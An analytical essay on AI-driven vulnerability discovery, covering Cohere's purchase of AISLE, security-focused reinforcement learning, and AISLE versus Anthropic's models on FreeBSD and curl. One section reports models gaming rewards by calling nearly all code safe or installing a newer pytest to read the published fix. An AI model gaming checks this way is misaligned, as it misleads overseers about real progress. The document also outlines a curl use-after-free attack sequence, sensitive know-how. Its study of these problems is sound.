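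These two headline results come from different versions of the model. The version trained on about 3,000 recordings scored 31.3% on Terminal-Bench, while the one trained on 4,000, which did best on vulnerabilities, scored 28.8%. The gap is only two tasks out of 80, so it may mean nothing. A more useful comparison is with a model that Luo and colleagues trained on 4,000 recordings of ordinary terminal work, which scored 27.5%. Encouragingly for Cohere, training on security tasks improved general terminal work about as well as training on ordinary terminal work did, and it led to much better results on security (35.8% against 21.7%).

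Other results are harder to interpret. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter security model that gained 45.1 points on HotpotQA, a test of general questions that require several facts. But its reinforcement learning included mathematics and instruction-following, so the gain can't be attributed to security tasks alone, and its score on a test of security knowledge fell by 2.4 points. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) trained a model on computer-generated code-breaking puzzles. The model then did better on multiple-choice questions, a format not used in training, but the questions were still about cryptography.

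Xiaomi's model also improved at turning flaws into working attacks, a harder skill than the one its security tasks covered. On ExploitGym, which tests this skill, it scored 17.8, compared with 0.2 for its predecessor and 30.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Training on ordinary programming does not reliably make a model good at security. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained for software engineering, and it did worse than the original model on every security benchmark. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compared related models before and after coding-oriented training and found effects ranging from serious decline to clear improvement. This probably helps Cohere's case more than any of the transfer results, because a developer that wants a model to be good at security would benefit from having people who know how to design security training tasks.

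### Passing the check without repairing the flaw

Reinforcement learning makes a model better at whatever earns the reward, which may not be what its trainers wanted. Researchers call this problem reward hacking. Li and colleagues encountered it when they rewarded their model for naming the right type of flaw. Naming the type was much harder than recognising safe code, and the model learned to call nearly all code safe. They got better results by rewarding a correct explanation of the cause, which required a large language model as the judge. That judge agreed with human reviewers in 399 of 400 sampled cases, though it is still easier to fool than a test that checks whether a program crashes.

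Crash tests can also miss incomplete repairs. *P2Patch* (2026) used one agent to repair 101 known vulnerabilities and another to attack the repairs. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found another way to exploit the same vulnerability after a patch had blocked the original attack. A training program that checked only the original attack would have rewarded those incomplete repairs.

Models may also look up the answer. When Xiaomi's researchers asked a model to repair an old version of pytest, a testing tool, it installed a newer version and read the published fix. The tests would have passed, but the model would have learned to search for other people's repairs.

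Better checking can deal with much of this:

- Lbath and colleagues, when grading attempts for their tool-rewriting method, also ran variants of the crashing input and a set of normal sample files.
- *P2Patch* makes every successful new attack a permanent requirement that the final repair must meet.
- *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) generates extra tests to block known cheats, and discards any test that would also reject the correct repair.
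- Xiaomi cut the network connection, removed leftover files that gave away answers, and set an agent to look for ways to cheat until it could find no more.

During Xiaomi's final run, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts. The real rate may be higher, since that figure only includes cheating the monitors caught.

AISLE could contribute a year of maintainers' decisions on the analyzer's repairs, which most of these researchers lack. A maintainer notices when a patch blocks one attack but leaves the underlying mistake, or when it fixes the mistake but makes the code worse. Cohere hasn't announced that it will use these decisions in training. They come too slowly and are too few for grading every attempt, but Cohere could use them to test whether an automatic checker is rewarding the right repairs.

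### Where the training tasks would come from

Before AISLE's 650 or so CVEs can be used as training material, each needs a working copy of the old software, an input that triggers the flaw, and tests for the repair. According to Luo and colleagues, experts report spending between 5 and 24 hours on this for a single CVE. Their system averaged 48 minutes, but of the 499 recent CVEs on which it reported success, 187 failed a human check, often because it had built a mock-up in place of the real software. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of the field, also concluded that checks that rely on running code are often weak or unavailable for vulnerability work.

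The shortage is easing, though. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source programs with odd inputs, has found tens of thousands of confirmed flaws, and Xiaomi drew on it for training. *CyberForge* (2026) plants new flaws in real projects, so the correct answer is already known. Training on these flaws raised Gemma-4-E4B's repair rate modestly, from 6.0% to 10.7%. *CyberFactory* (2026) publishes a complete method for turning real vulnerabilities into training tasks.

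A large training run may not need many security tasks. Xiaomi used 1,568 tasks in each training step. The 4% share for security is about 63 tasks per step, or roughly 1,900 over the 30 steps it charts. If that is about the right scale, AISLE's collection would contribute meaningfully once somebody had prepared it. But the small number also weakens the argument that Cohere needed to buy AISLE for its data, because the older flaws are public and competitors can prepare them too.

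Newly found flaws are better than older ones for testing models. Luo and colleagues tested models on vulnerabilities published before and after each model's release, and almost all the models did worse on the later ones. They attribute this mainly to the models' familiarity with the older software. A vulnerability AISLE has just found has no published repair for a model to remember or download, so it makes an unusually fair test for a few weeks. This supports the "evaluate" half of Cohere's claim, which seems to be the stronger half. Testing needs dozens of good problems rather than thousands, and Cohere could start without changing how it trains its models.

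Cohere would have to handle such tests carefully, because information about an unrepaired flaw is dangerous. It also sells customers control over their data, so it can't turn flaws from a bank's private code into training tasks without the bank's permission. Unless customers agree to share these flaws, the division's commercial work may add few training tasks.

### Cohere's models and money

Cohere has a model family to train, but its standing in security work is hard to establish. The training claim concerns the Command language models or a successor, because the three models that Cohere marked as new in November (Parse, Embed and Rerank) process or find documents and would not be used for hours of program repair.

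Cohere gave no security scores for its models when it announced the AISLE deal. Its models are also missing from the comparisons by Lbath, Li, Luo and Xiaomi, which together cover models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and others. These studies therefore provide no evidence of whether Command is good or bad at security work. If it is a weak starting model, it would learn slowly, as Gemma-4-E4B did.

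Money looks like less of an obstacle. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its largest model and $0.9 million for a smaller one. *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere* (Potter, 2026) reports that the Canadian government agreed to take the stake in October, with a promise that the company would stay Canadian. The stake is part of a Series E, a late round of private funding, which Cohere says could reach $7 billion. Both Cohere figures may be in Canadian dollars, since Digital Journal, which published the report, is a Canadian outlet. In either currency, Ottawa's share is hundreds of times what Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning.

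The comparison makes Cohere's position look somewhat better than it is. Xiaomi's $2.6 million does not include building the original model, which involved 30 trillion tokens (fragments of text and other data). Xiaomi also used thousands of GPUs in a single run, while Cohere needs its computing power for customers as well as research. Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha, signed on 16 September (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*), should add researchers. But Cohere (2026) also committed that day to investing in both Canada and Germany, so it will have to divide the money between security research and many other uses.

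Cohere does not appear to have published any results from the combination, such as a Command model trained on AISLE's problems or a test of the analyzer running on Command. This is unsurprising, since the purchase is only weeks old. The most informative early result would compare how the analyzer performs on the same code when it runs on Command, on the best outside model, and later on a version of Command trained on security tasks.

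## The view that the system matters more than the model

Before the sale, AISLE's founders spent much of 2026 arguing that the model was not the most important part of a system like theirs. Fort and Vlček held that AI models are unevenly good at security work, which Fort called the "jagged frontier". A model may spot a subtle flaw and then fail an easy exercise, and a bigger or more expensive model isn't reliably better. A company with a good system for searching and checking could therefore match a single leading model while using cheap or open-weight ones. Fort wrote that the system, not the model, was the "moat", the advantage competitors can't easily copy.

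This view was convenient for AISLE, which had a system but no model of its own. It was testable, though, and AISLE published a fair amount of evidence for it.

### Eight cheap models and two famous flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it made available only to selected organisations. It said the model had found thousands of zero-days, including a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old flaw in another, OpenBSD. Fort replied the same day in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He had given the code containing those two flaws to eight cheap models, six of them open-weight. Each model answered in a single exchange, with no tools and no way to run code.

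The FreeBSD function could copy up to 400 bytes from a network message into the 96 bytes left in a block of memory, without checking that they fitted. In the prompt, Fort told the models that the data came from the network and that the sender set its length. All eight models found the flaw. The smallest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

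The OpenBSD flaw was harder to identify because it depends on very large numbers wrapping round in a computer's arithmetic, which lets one value pass two checks that should exclude each other. Fort acknowledged that the prompts often contained hints, such as advice to consider wraparound. Even so, only GPT-OSS-120b identified the whole flaw.

Fort also included results from an older exercise that uses a few lines of Java. The code looks open to attack but discards the attacker's input, so the right answer is that nobody can currently exploit it.

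| Model | FreeBSD flaw | Same function after repair (correct runs) | OpenBSD flaw (AISLE's grade) | Harmless Java code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Found | 3 of 3 | A+ | Wrong |
| Kimi K2 | Found | 0 of 3 | A- | Right |
| Gemma 4 31B | Found | 0 of 1 | B+ | Wrong |
| DeepSeek R1 | Found | 0 of 3 | B- | Right |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Found | Not tested | C+ | Wrong |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Found | 0 of 3 | C | Right |
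| Codestral 2508 | Found | 1 of 3 | D | Wrong |
| Qwen3 32B | Found | 2 of 3 | F | Right in 3 of 4 |

The models' rankings change from test to test. Qwen3 32B gave the FreeBSD flaw the correct severity score but called the OpenBSD code robust. The Java exercise is the weakest part of the evidence, because Fort first ran it in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model by April 2026, passed it.

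Fort added the results on repaired code two days after publication. A reader, Chase Brower, had given GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this "a very fair test" and ran it on seven of the eight models. They caught the flaw in all 20 runs on the original code but gave the right answer in only 6 of 19 runs on the repaired code.

This makes the eight-out-of-eight result weaker evidence, because a model that called every function vulnerable would have scored the same. Fort answered, reasonably, that the system around the model exists to catch such errors, but the April test didn't include one.

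### A selected passage and a whole codebase

The main objection, which came quickly, was that recognising a flaw in a selected passage is much easier than finding it among millions of lines. On the forum Hacker News, johnfn wrote that a model can find a needle in a haystack "if you first find the needle yourself, tell it exactly where to look". According to the same comment, Fort's FreeBSD prompt included only 27 lines of the function.

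*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that people had cited AISLE's test as proof that anyone could point a cheap model at a large codebase and get Mythos's results, which went far beyond what the test had shown. As evidence against that claim, the essay cited an experiment in which the security company Semgrep gave open and leading models tools and the specific files containing the two flaws, but no hint of what was wrong.

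When a model searches a large codebase, avoiding false reports matters at least as much as finding flaws. The kernel of the FreeBSD operating system, for example, has about 35,000 files. If a model wrongly flagged 1% of them, someone would have 350 false reports to read. If it were wrong as often as Fort's models were on the repaired function (13 runs in 19), there would be about 24,000. The real number would be lower, because a freshly repaired function looks unusually like a flawed one.

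Fort had conceded much of this in advance. He wrote that the models' scores were an upper limit on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous search, and that a well-designed system would narrow the code down to passages like the ones he had used. That is probably true, but the narrowing is a large part of the search.

### Scanning everything

A week later AISLE tried the larger task. Fort's *System Over Model* describes nano-analyzer, a small scanner AISLE published, which scans every file instead of choosing where to look. For each file, a cheap model first writes a short briefing on what the code does and where outside data enters. In a second request, the model uses the briefing to look for flaws. It then reviews each suspected flaw over several rounds, searching the rest of the code for evidence, and decides in a final request whether to keep the finding.

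Fort first tested the scanner on the known FreeBSD flaw, this time giving it the whole 1,653-line file. He used three models in both this test and the earlier one, so comparing their results can show what the system added.

| Model | Flaw found, one question about one function | Flaw found, scanner on whole file | Repair recognised, one question | Repair recognised, scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
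| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

GPT-OSS-20b went from always misjudging the repair to never misjudging it, although it now missed the flaw once. This is the best evidence in either article for the founders' view, because the system changed while the model stayed the same. But the samples are tiny, and Fort counted a result on a repaired file as correct if the scanner didn't report this particular flaw, so false alarms about other parts of the file would not have lowered the score.

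AISLE then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, 7.5 million lines, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. The scan took ten hours. Hundreds of suspected flaws passed the automatic review, but many were false alarms. AISLE sorted them by confidence, examined the top 30 to 40 by hand with help from AI coding assistants, and found that some were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one mistake in the same network code as Anthropic's showcase flaw, and AISLE privately reported a memory error that had been in the kernel for about 26 years. FreeBSD had not yet judged how serious the memory error was.

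Fort put the total API cost at under $100, including a scan of OpenBSD and all the tests. That excludes the researchers' time, and he didn't say whether it includes the coding assistants. He compared it with the tens of thousands of dollars Anthropic had quoted, but that money paid for different work, including a thousand attempts on OpenBSD, and produced dozens of other findings.

So cheap models can find real, unknown flaws in a large codebase without anyone telling them where to look. That answers the simplest form of the objection, but it doesn't establish that they would have found the flaws that Mythos found in practice. Fort showed that the scanner flags the FreeBSD flaw when it reads the right file, but not that the finding would have ranked among the 30 or 40 that people examined. He also wrote that this approach would probably miss most of the OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found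 with its full analyzer. For the OpenSSL test, he had picked the flaw that the models caught most reliably, and GPT-5.4-nano still found it in only one of three runs.

Outsiders got mixed results. When clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, both open-weight models at first seemed to miss the known flaw, though a second run complicated that result. Niels Provos had more success with his own system. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), he reports using it with two publicly available Claude models and the open-weight GLM 5.1 to reproduce Anthropic's findings and discover new zero-days. Like Fort, he concluded that much of the ability lies in the software directing the model.

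### The FreeBSD advisories

AISLE's stronger results on FreeBSD came from its full analyzer. On 13 April it found three vulnerabilities, which AISLE reported the next day and FreeBSD fixed on 29 April.

The most serious flaw was in dhclient, the program that asks a network for an address when a computer connects. AISLE dates the mistake back 21 years. A hostile machine on the same local network could send a reply that eventually let it run commands with full control of the victim's computer. The second flaw, in the same program, let a crafted reply write outside the memory set aside for it. The third was in libnv, a library that programs use to exchange data, and only an attacker who could already run programs on the machine could exploit it. In late May AISLE described it alongside two related flaws, one in ping6, a network testing tool that runs with full privileges. The demonstration crashed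 ping6 but did not take over the machine.

AISLE called its April findings critical. That seems fair for the first, though the attacker has to be on the victim's own network. Any attacker who could reach FreeBSD's file-sharing service could exploit the flaw Anthropic showcased.

Fort's *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* counts three advisories for each company. FreeBSD published eight security advisories in April and credited three to Joshua Rogers of AISLE and two to Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, "using Claude". Fort generously gave Anthropic a third for the showcase flaw, whose advisory came out on 26 March. The equal counts are weak evidence of which system is better, because AISLE searched after Anthropic had finished and could only find what remained, while Anthropic was spreading its effort over many other programs.

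The larger problem is that AISLE didn't name the models behind these findings. It said only that they were "far cheaper" than Mythos and gave no costs. The advisories are good evidence that a company without Mythos can find serious flaws in code that Anthropic had searched, but they can't show that small or open-weight models are enough, because the analyzer may have been using an expensive public model for the hard parts. Rogers also verified the findings and wrote the demonstrations himself.

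Some of the evidence from FreeBSD is also awkward for AISLE. Calif's *The Taking of FreeBSD One Two Three* describes an audit that began in March with a single prompt to Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming tool, running on Opus 4.6. The audit found flaws that let outsiders take control of some FreeBSD machines. Like AISLE, Calif did not use Mythos, but it also seems not to have used an elaborate security system.

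### Vlček on the price of a flaw

If cheap models can find flaws, customers may not need to pay AISLE to find them. In March, the German security firm SRLabs argued on its *Research Blog* that the bottleneck was shifting from discovery to verification. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, published on 23 July, Vlček argued that discovery was not becoming a commodity.

He conceded that it had become easy to find shallow flaws, especially in code nobody had examined seriously, and to reproduce attacks on flaws already made public. But everyone who gives the same prompt to the same public model finds much the same flaws, which quickly lose their value because defenders fix them. The valuable flaws are those only one party knows about, and each improvement in tools uncovers a new layer of them.

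As evidence, Vlček cited the prices brokers pay for exploits, or working attacks. He said the top price was $1.5 million in 2016 and $2.5 million in 2019, and is now $7 million to $9 million for an attack that takes over a modern smartphone without the owner touching anything. Exploits for the Chrome and Safari browsers sell for $3 million. He argued that if AI had made discovery a commodity, the new supply should have pushed these prices down.

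The prices rose by about 19% a year from 2016 to 2019 and by 16% to 20% a year from 2019 to 2026. The trend therefore started well before AI was any good at this work, and these figures show no obvious change since. But they include no data point between 2019 and 2026, so it is unclear from them what happened in the past year or two, which is the period in dispute.

Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, distinguishes a flaw, a basic means of exploiting it, a chain of several exploits, and the access that an attacker finally gains. Each has its own price, and Ellis blames most confusion about the market on mixing them up. Vlček's $9 million figure is the price of a finished chain, not of discovering a flaw. That price could rise because phones have become harder to attack, even if individual flaws were getting cheaper to find. In April, Fort had set aside the construction of attacks as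 less relevant to defenders, yet Vlček's best evidence comes from the market for such attacks.

Pixee's *A $500K Exploit, Found for $25. Then Weaponized in 72 Hours* (2026), a security vendor's newsletter published the day before his essay, offers a counter-example. It reported that an AI had found a serious flaw in the WordPress publishing system for about $25. If the exploit was worth the $500,000 in the title, finding the flaw cost a tiny fraction of its value. But the $25 may cover only the attempt that succeeded. Anthropic said that the run that found its OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

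Vlček's other argument is stronger. He wrote that different analysis systems, run on identical code, produce findings that "barely overlap". Such findings are not interchangeable, so they are not a commodity. The FreeBSD flaws that AISLE found fit this description, because nobody else had reported them. But the overlap can be considerable when many people search the same code, as it was in OpenSSL's April release.

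Vlček seems right that hard discoveries remain scarce, though the broker prices are weak evidence for it. His view is in tension with Fort's claim in April that discovery was "broadly accessible" with current models. Both can be right if anyone can find the common flaws but the rare ones still need a specialised system. But then AISLE's system has to keep finding flaws that the next public model can't find with a simple prompt.

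### Why sell to a model developer?

The slogan that the system is the moat overstates what Fort argued. Taken literally, it makes selling the system to a company whose main business is models look odd. Fort wrote that how much a security system finds depends on the model's intelligence, how much text it can process per dollar and per second, and the expertise built into the system and the organisation. In *System Over Model* he called a more intelligent model and a wider search "complementary, not competing". His tests also suggest that the model matters, since GPT-OSS-120b did much better than Qwen3 32B with the same scanner, and the small models could not find most of AISLE's OpenSSL flaws.

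Access to training is part of the answer. Brejlová reported that when the deal closed, Vlček said Fort would move "even closer" to the most advanced AI models. This fits Cohere's claim that model and system reinforce each other.

Vlček's July essay suggests a further reason, though he didn't draw the conclusion himself. He warned that a defender who relies on the same public model as the attacker finds the same flaws at the same time, which he called "a tie" rather than a defense. A model that Cohere trained on security problems and kept out of general release could break the tie. A good system can also break it, and AISLE was already selling one.

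Searching every file takes a great deal of computing even with cheap models, and Vlček noted that at scale it "can get very expensive very fast". Cohere has the capital to pay for it and already has customers who might want such searches. In his November announcement, Vlček spoke of "much wider possibilities".

In 2026 the founders also warned about losing access to AI models. Anthropic's most advanced models became temporarily unavailable to customers outside the United States in June, and AISLE told defenders that they were "one government directive away" from losing such tools. Vlček published two essays on the subject that month, according to AISLE's blog. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, made a similar case, telling Fortune (2026) that renting AI rather than owning it was a national security risk.

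Open-weight models already solve part of this problem, since nobody can withdraw a model that a customer has downloaded. AI Founders' *Na kód už stačí otevřený model za třetinu ceny* (2026) cites an autumn report by the AI platform Hugging Face that puts open-weight models two to five months behind the leading closed models and almost level in programming. AISLE could have kept using them, but it couldn't control whether their developers would keep publishing new ones or make them any better at security. Cohere can promise to do both with its own models.

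The sale is therefore compatible with what Fort's tests showed, though not with the slogan. Cohere also has a reason to keep the analyzer "model-agnostic by design", as Fort called it, because the best model in those tests varied widely from task to task.

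## The view that leading general models will do this work themselves

AISLE's founders expected customers to keep needing a specialised system, whichever model ran inside it. The opposing view is that the companies with the most capable models will take over the work, because each new model depends less on such a system and its maker can afford to scan important software for free. If so, what Cohere bought loses value with every release from Anthropic or OpenAI, and Cohere's own models would have to keep up with those companies' models at reading code.

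### The case for the model makers

Models need less guidance than they used to. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compares the team's work in 2024 and 2026. In 2024, its AI-assisted research covered one narrow class of flaw, and people had to design the workflow and set much of the strategy in advance. In 2026, an agent could start from a broad goal, decide where in the code to look, build a test attack, and try again when the test failed.

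Anthropic reported similar results for Claude Opus 4.6, saying that the model found severe flaws without custom prompts or security tools built for the task, according to eSecurity Planet's *Claude Opus 4.6 Exposes Hundreds of Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. Calif's audit of FreeBSD, which began with a single prompt to the same model, fits that description.

According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic*, a news report on the project, Mythos found more than 23,000 potential vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726 (91%), of which over 1,000 were high or critical in severity. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects, counting the work of several Claude models. AISLE's tally that month was about 650 CVEs, which is not directly comparable with Anthropic's count of disclosures. AISLE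 had more CVEs, since Anthropic's disclosures had led to 230 CVE records (plus 503 advisories on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code).

Anthropic also scans important open-source projects for free. Projects apply to its OSS Scanner, which periodically searches their code on Anthropic's machines and sends the maintainers what it finds. This threatens AISLE's reputation more directly than its income. Projects like curl were never going to pay AISLE much, but Anthropic could find their flaws before AISLE does.

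The income is at risk from a different product. Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes a service much like AISLE's analyzer, which scans a company's code on a schedule, checks each finding and drafts a patch for a person to approve. OpenAI has Codex Security. *The AI Vulnerability Storm*, a report from Sonatype, a vendor in the same business, lists four mature programmes already producing CVEs: AISLE, Anthropic, Codex Security and the security company XBOW.

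A model maker can also use its newest model before anyone else, and it pays only the running costs, while a company like AISLE pays the list price or settles for an open-weight model. The model maker would keep these advantages even if the system around the model mattered a great deal.

The evidence doesn't show that the model alone is enough. Claude Security has separate steps for finding, checking and repairing, so Anthropic has evidently built a system too, and it relied on outside firms to review Mythos's findings. The model makers have shown that they can build the system themselves. That is probably worse news for AISLE, because a specialist can compete with a rival that has only a good model.

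### NOVA, a system built on several leading models

Unit 42's own Network and Open-Source Vulnerability Analyzer (NOVA) is the best example of a middle position, since it uses several leading models inside software that Unit 42 wrote. One agent chooses the scanning strategy for a project. Others read the code in parallel and rank possible vulnerabilities, and further agents write test attacks and replay them in a clean environment. Another group tries to disprove the findings. People take part only in the final review.

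In two months NOVA scanned 3,915 projects and produced 14,090 confirmed findings. About 40% were high or critical under version 4.0 of the CVSS formula, or 29% under version 3.1. The findings were unevenly spread. Seventeen PHP projects accounted for 2,740, about 161 each, while 2,197 JavaScript and TypeScript projects averaged 1.3.

"Confirmed" here means that NOVA's automatic checks could reproduce the flaw. Reproducing a flaw is good evidence that a program misbehaves but weaker evidence that the flaw matters, as curl's maintainers found with another company's reports in November.

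Both sides can cite NOVA as evidence. Nearly every model Unit 42 evaluated, including open-weight ones, could find real vulnerabilities. But Unit 42 also wrote that a single model asked to find vulnerabilities "will produce too much noise" and miss whole classes of flaws, and that better agents make the design of the surrounding software more important.

Its most useful experiment compared models on the same 14 projects. The model with the most findings had 235, including 185 that no other model found. The model with the fewest had 139, including 93 that no other model found. These results suggest that a company using only its own model would miss a lot, which favours AISLE's practice of mixing models. That counts against Anthropic and OpenAI, and would count equally against Cohere if it ever moved the analyzer entirely to Command. However, a large security company can also do what AISLE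 does, as Palo Alto Networks has done.

### Rival tools on the same program

curl is the nearest thing to a common test. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and leads it, lets almost anyone point a tool at it and then publishes what came of it. The curl team also decides for itself which findings count as vulnerabilities and grades them Low, Medium, High or Critical.

AISLE had five curl CVEs to its name from late 2025, and the project began using its analyzer in February 2026. This is the record since then:

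| Date in 2026 | Tool | Result | curl's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | Mythos | 1 confirmed CVE | Low |
| 24 June | AISLE | 6 of the 18 CVEs in the release | At least four Low |
| 24 August | Mythos and Codex Security | Nothing new | None |
| 24–27 August | AISLE | 29 reports, leading to 6 CVEs | All Low |
| 15 September | OSS Scanner | 1 CVE, published in October | High |
| 14 October | AISLE | 18 of the 24 CVEs in the release | All below High |
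| 5 November | OSS Scanner | 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 5 confirmed | All Low |

Stenberg was not impressed by the first result, and in his blog post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) he called the publicity around the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". According to AISLE (2026), the post set off a wave of research on curl that ended in June with a release that had more CVEs than any before it. AISLE found six of them, including a mistake more than 25 years old. The next AI security company found three, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each.

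AISLE got its best publicity in August. On the 24th, Stenberg wrote that only three CVEs were waiting for the next release, that Mythos could find no more, and that Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its analyzer, and a day later Stenberg posted "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29". Fort (2026) points out in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that the empty results were public before AISLE had any of its own, so nobody could have chosen the baseline afterwards. This makes the comparison stronger. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of the Linux kernel, replied that he was seeing the same in the kernel: "No idea what Aisle is doing differently, but wow..."

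curl's release of 14 October fixed 24 CVEs, 18 of them AISLE's. AISLE's announcement that day, which Stenberg (2026) links to in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits its audit of curl with a different 24, made up of the 18 in that release and six others. Those six are almost certainly the ones from August, since AISLE's 35 curl CVEs comprise five from 2025, six from June, six from August and 18 from October, with none left over. A later customer story from AISLE attributes only the 18 to the audit.

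By any of these counts, AISLE has found more CVEs in curl than any other group or person. Stenberg wrote that the project had "nothing but positive experiences" working with the company.

### The flaw that AISLE did not report first

AISLE's total does not include the most serious curl flaw of the year. *A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026) credits that flaw to Luna Tong of Anthropic, who reported it on 15 September using OSS Scanner. According to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026), curl had published only two other High-rated flaws since 2021, the last in 2023.

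The flaw is a use-after-free, meaning that a program goes on using a piece of memory after giving it up. An attack would go like this:

1. Someone uses curl to upload a file to a malicious server.
2. The server pauses the upload and then cancels it, while keeping the connection open.
3. curl ends the transfer but keeps a stray reference to the memory that described it, and the application then frees that memory.
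4. While cleaning up, curl sends the server a request that leaks where things sit in its memory, and stores the server's reply in the freed space.
5. curl follows an address in that space, which the server has just overwritten, and so runs the attacker's code.

Stenberg thinks a successful attack is unlikely. The upload has to be roughly 135 KB, the attacker has only about 23 bytes to work with, and memory layout differs between systems. A crash is the most likely outcome. The curl team still took the risk seriously enough to bring the next release forward by two weeks.

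The last curl release before Tong's report was on 2 September, so the flaw was very probably already in the code when AISLE reviewed all of it in late August. It was probably also there when Mythos found nothing. So when a good tool finds no flaws, that is poor evidence that the code has none, whoever makes the tool. AISLE has found by far the most curl CVEs, but Anthropic found the most important one.

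### Forty-five claims in one email

curl decided to join OSS Scanner because of the High-rated flaw. Max Dymond, a maintainer, applied at the end of October, and early on 5 November an automated email arrived listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Anthropic's analysis had rated one of the 45 Medium and the rest Low.

Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the curl team confirmed five vulnerabilities, about 11%, and rated all five Low, including the one reported as Medium. Another 36 were bugs with no security importance, and three weren't bugs. The last was "completely wrong". Its suggested fix would have replaced correct code with a version that created the vulnerability the report described.

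Of the 45 reports, 41 pointed to something real, which is a good rate, but the scanner labelled far too many of them vulnerabilities. In this batch, 80% turned out to be bugs but not vulnerabilities, compared with about 43% of ordinary reports to curl earlier in the year. Stenberg called the reports high quality and the findings "trivial", and wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if this continued.

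By AISLE's account, six of the 29 reports in its August batch became CVEs (21%), 22 were ordinary bugs (76%), and one was false (3%). That is better than OSS Scanner's 11%, 80% and 9%, but the two batches look more alike than one would expect from the publicity around them. With samples this small, chance could easily produce the gap in confirmed vulnerabilities. curl had also raised its standard for a Low rating between the two batches, so some of OSS Scanner's 36 ordinary bugs might have earned a CVE in August.

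### Why the curl results don't settle the argument

Nobody designed the sequence as an experiment, and almost everything varied along with the tool.

It isn't clear which models were being compared. Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic has officially said which model OSS Scanner uses, and AISLE hasn't named the models behind its curl or FreeBSD findings. Anthropic's or OpenAI's models may have helped find some of AISLE's CVEs. If so, "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29" would compare two ways of using leading models.

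The code also changed between searches, as each release fixed flaws that earlier searches had found and added new code with new mistakes. AISLE's six in June came after Mythos had already searched curl. OSS Scanner's five in November came after AISLE's audit had removed 18, and the scanner still found 36 bugs that AISLE had either missed or chosen not to report. Each company can therefore say that it found what the other left. This is what one would expect from Vlček's claim that different systems' findings barely overlap, and from Unit 42's comparison of models.

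Effort is harder to compare because nobody has published costs. Stenberg wrote that several AISLE engineers had spent "a lot of time and energy" on curl over the year. An empty list in Codex Security may come from a routine scan that took nobody any time. A fair comparison would have each tool search the same version of curl on the same budget.

People made a difference too. Stenberg credits AISLE's findings to its tools "backed up by a team of skilled humans", and its employees have written several dozen changes to curl. Anthropic's most valuable finding came from a named researcher, in a report that Stenberg called awesome and that included a working demonstration, while its weakest batch came by automated email. That comparison rests on two cases from one company, but it suggests that the person who handles a tool's findings before they reach the maintainer deserves some of the credit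 usually given to the tool.

For most of 2026, AISLE's combination of software and staff found more minor flaws in one very closely examined program than the model makers' tools did. This makes it hard to believe that the leading models had already made such companies unnecessary. It isn't clear whether the lead will last, and OSS Scanner is only a few months old.

A tracker of AI-discovered zero-days at the University of California, Berkeley, allows a broader comparison. After curl's June release, Fort wrote that AISLE ranked above Anthropic in four of the tracker's eight categories: the number of zero-days with CVEs, the number of critical ones, the range of flaw types, and coverage of a standard list of the 25 most important types. Fort is an interested party, and even by that account AISLE did not lead in the other four. Counting CVEs also favours AISLE, because Anthropic's disclosures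 led mostly to GitHub advisories.

### The cost to maintainers

Whoever wins this contest, the people who maintain the software have to read the results. In September 2025, curl was getting three or four security reports a week, which a team of seven checked (Stenberg 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). In October 2026, about ten a day came in over one weekend and the days that followed (*Daniel's week*, Stenberg's email of 24 October), roughly 20 times the earlier rate. After that peak, the number fell to eight in the week ending 21 November, and the team confirmed none of them as a vulnerability. In his email of that date, Stenberg called this "somewhat more sensible".

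The number of published flaws has grown just as fast. curl's official list, *CVEs*, had 215 entries after the September release, and October's 24 brought the total to 239. The June, September and October releases account for 51 of those, more than a fifth of all the flaws curl has published in nearly 30 years.

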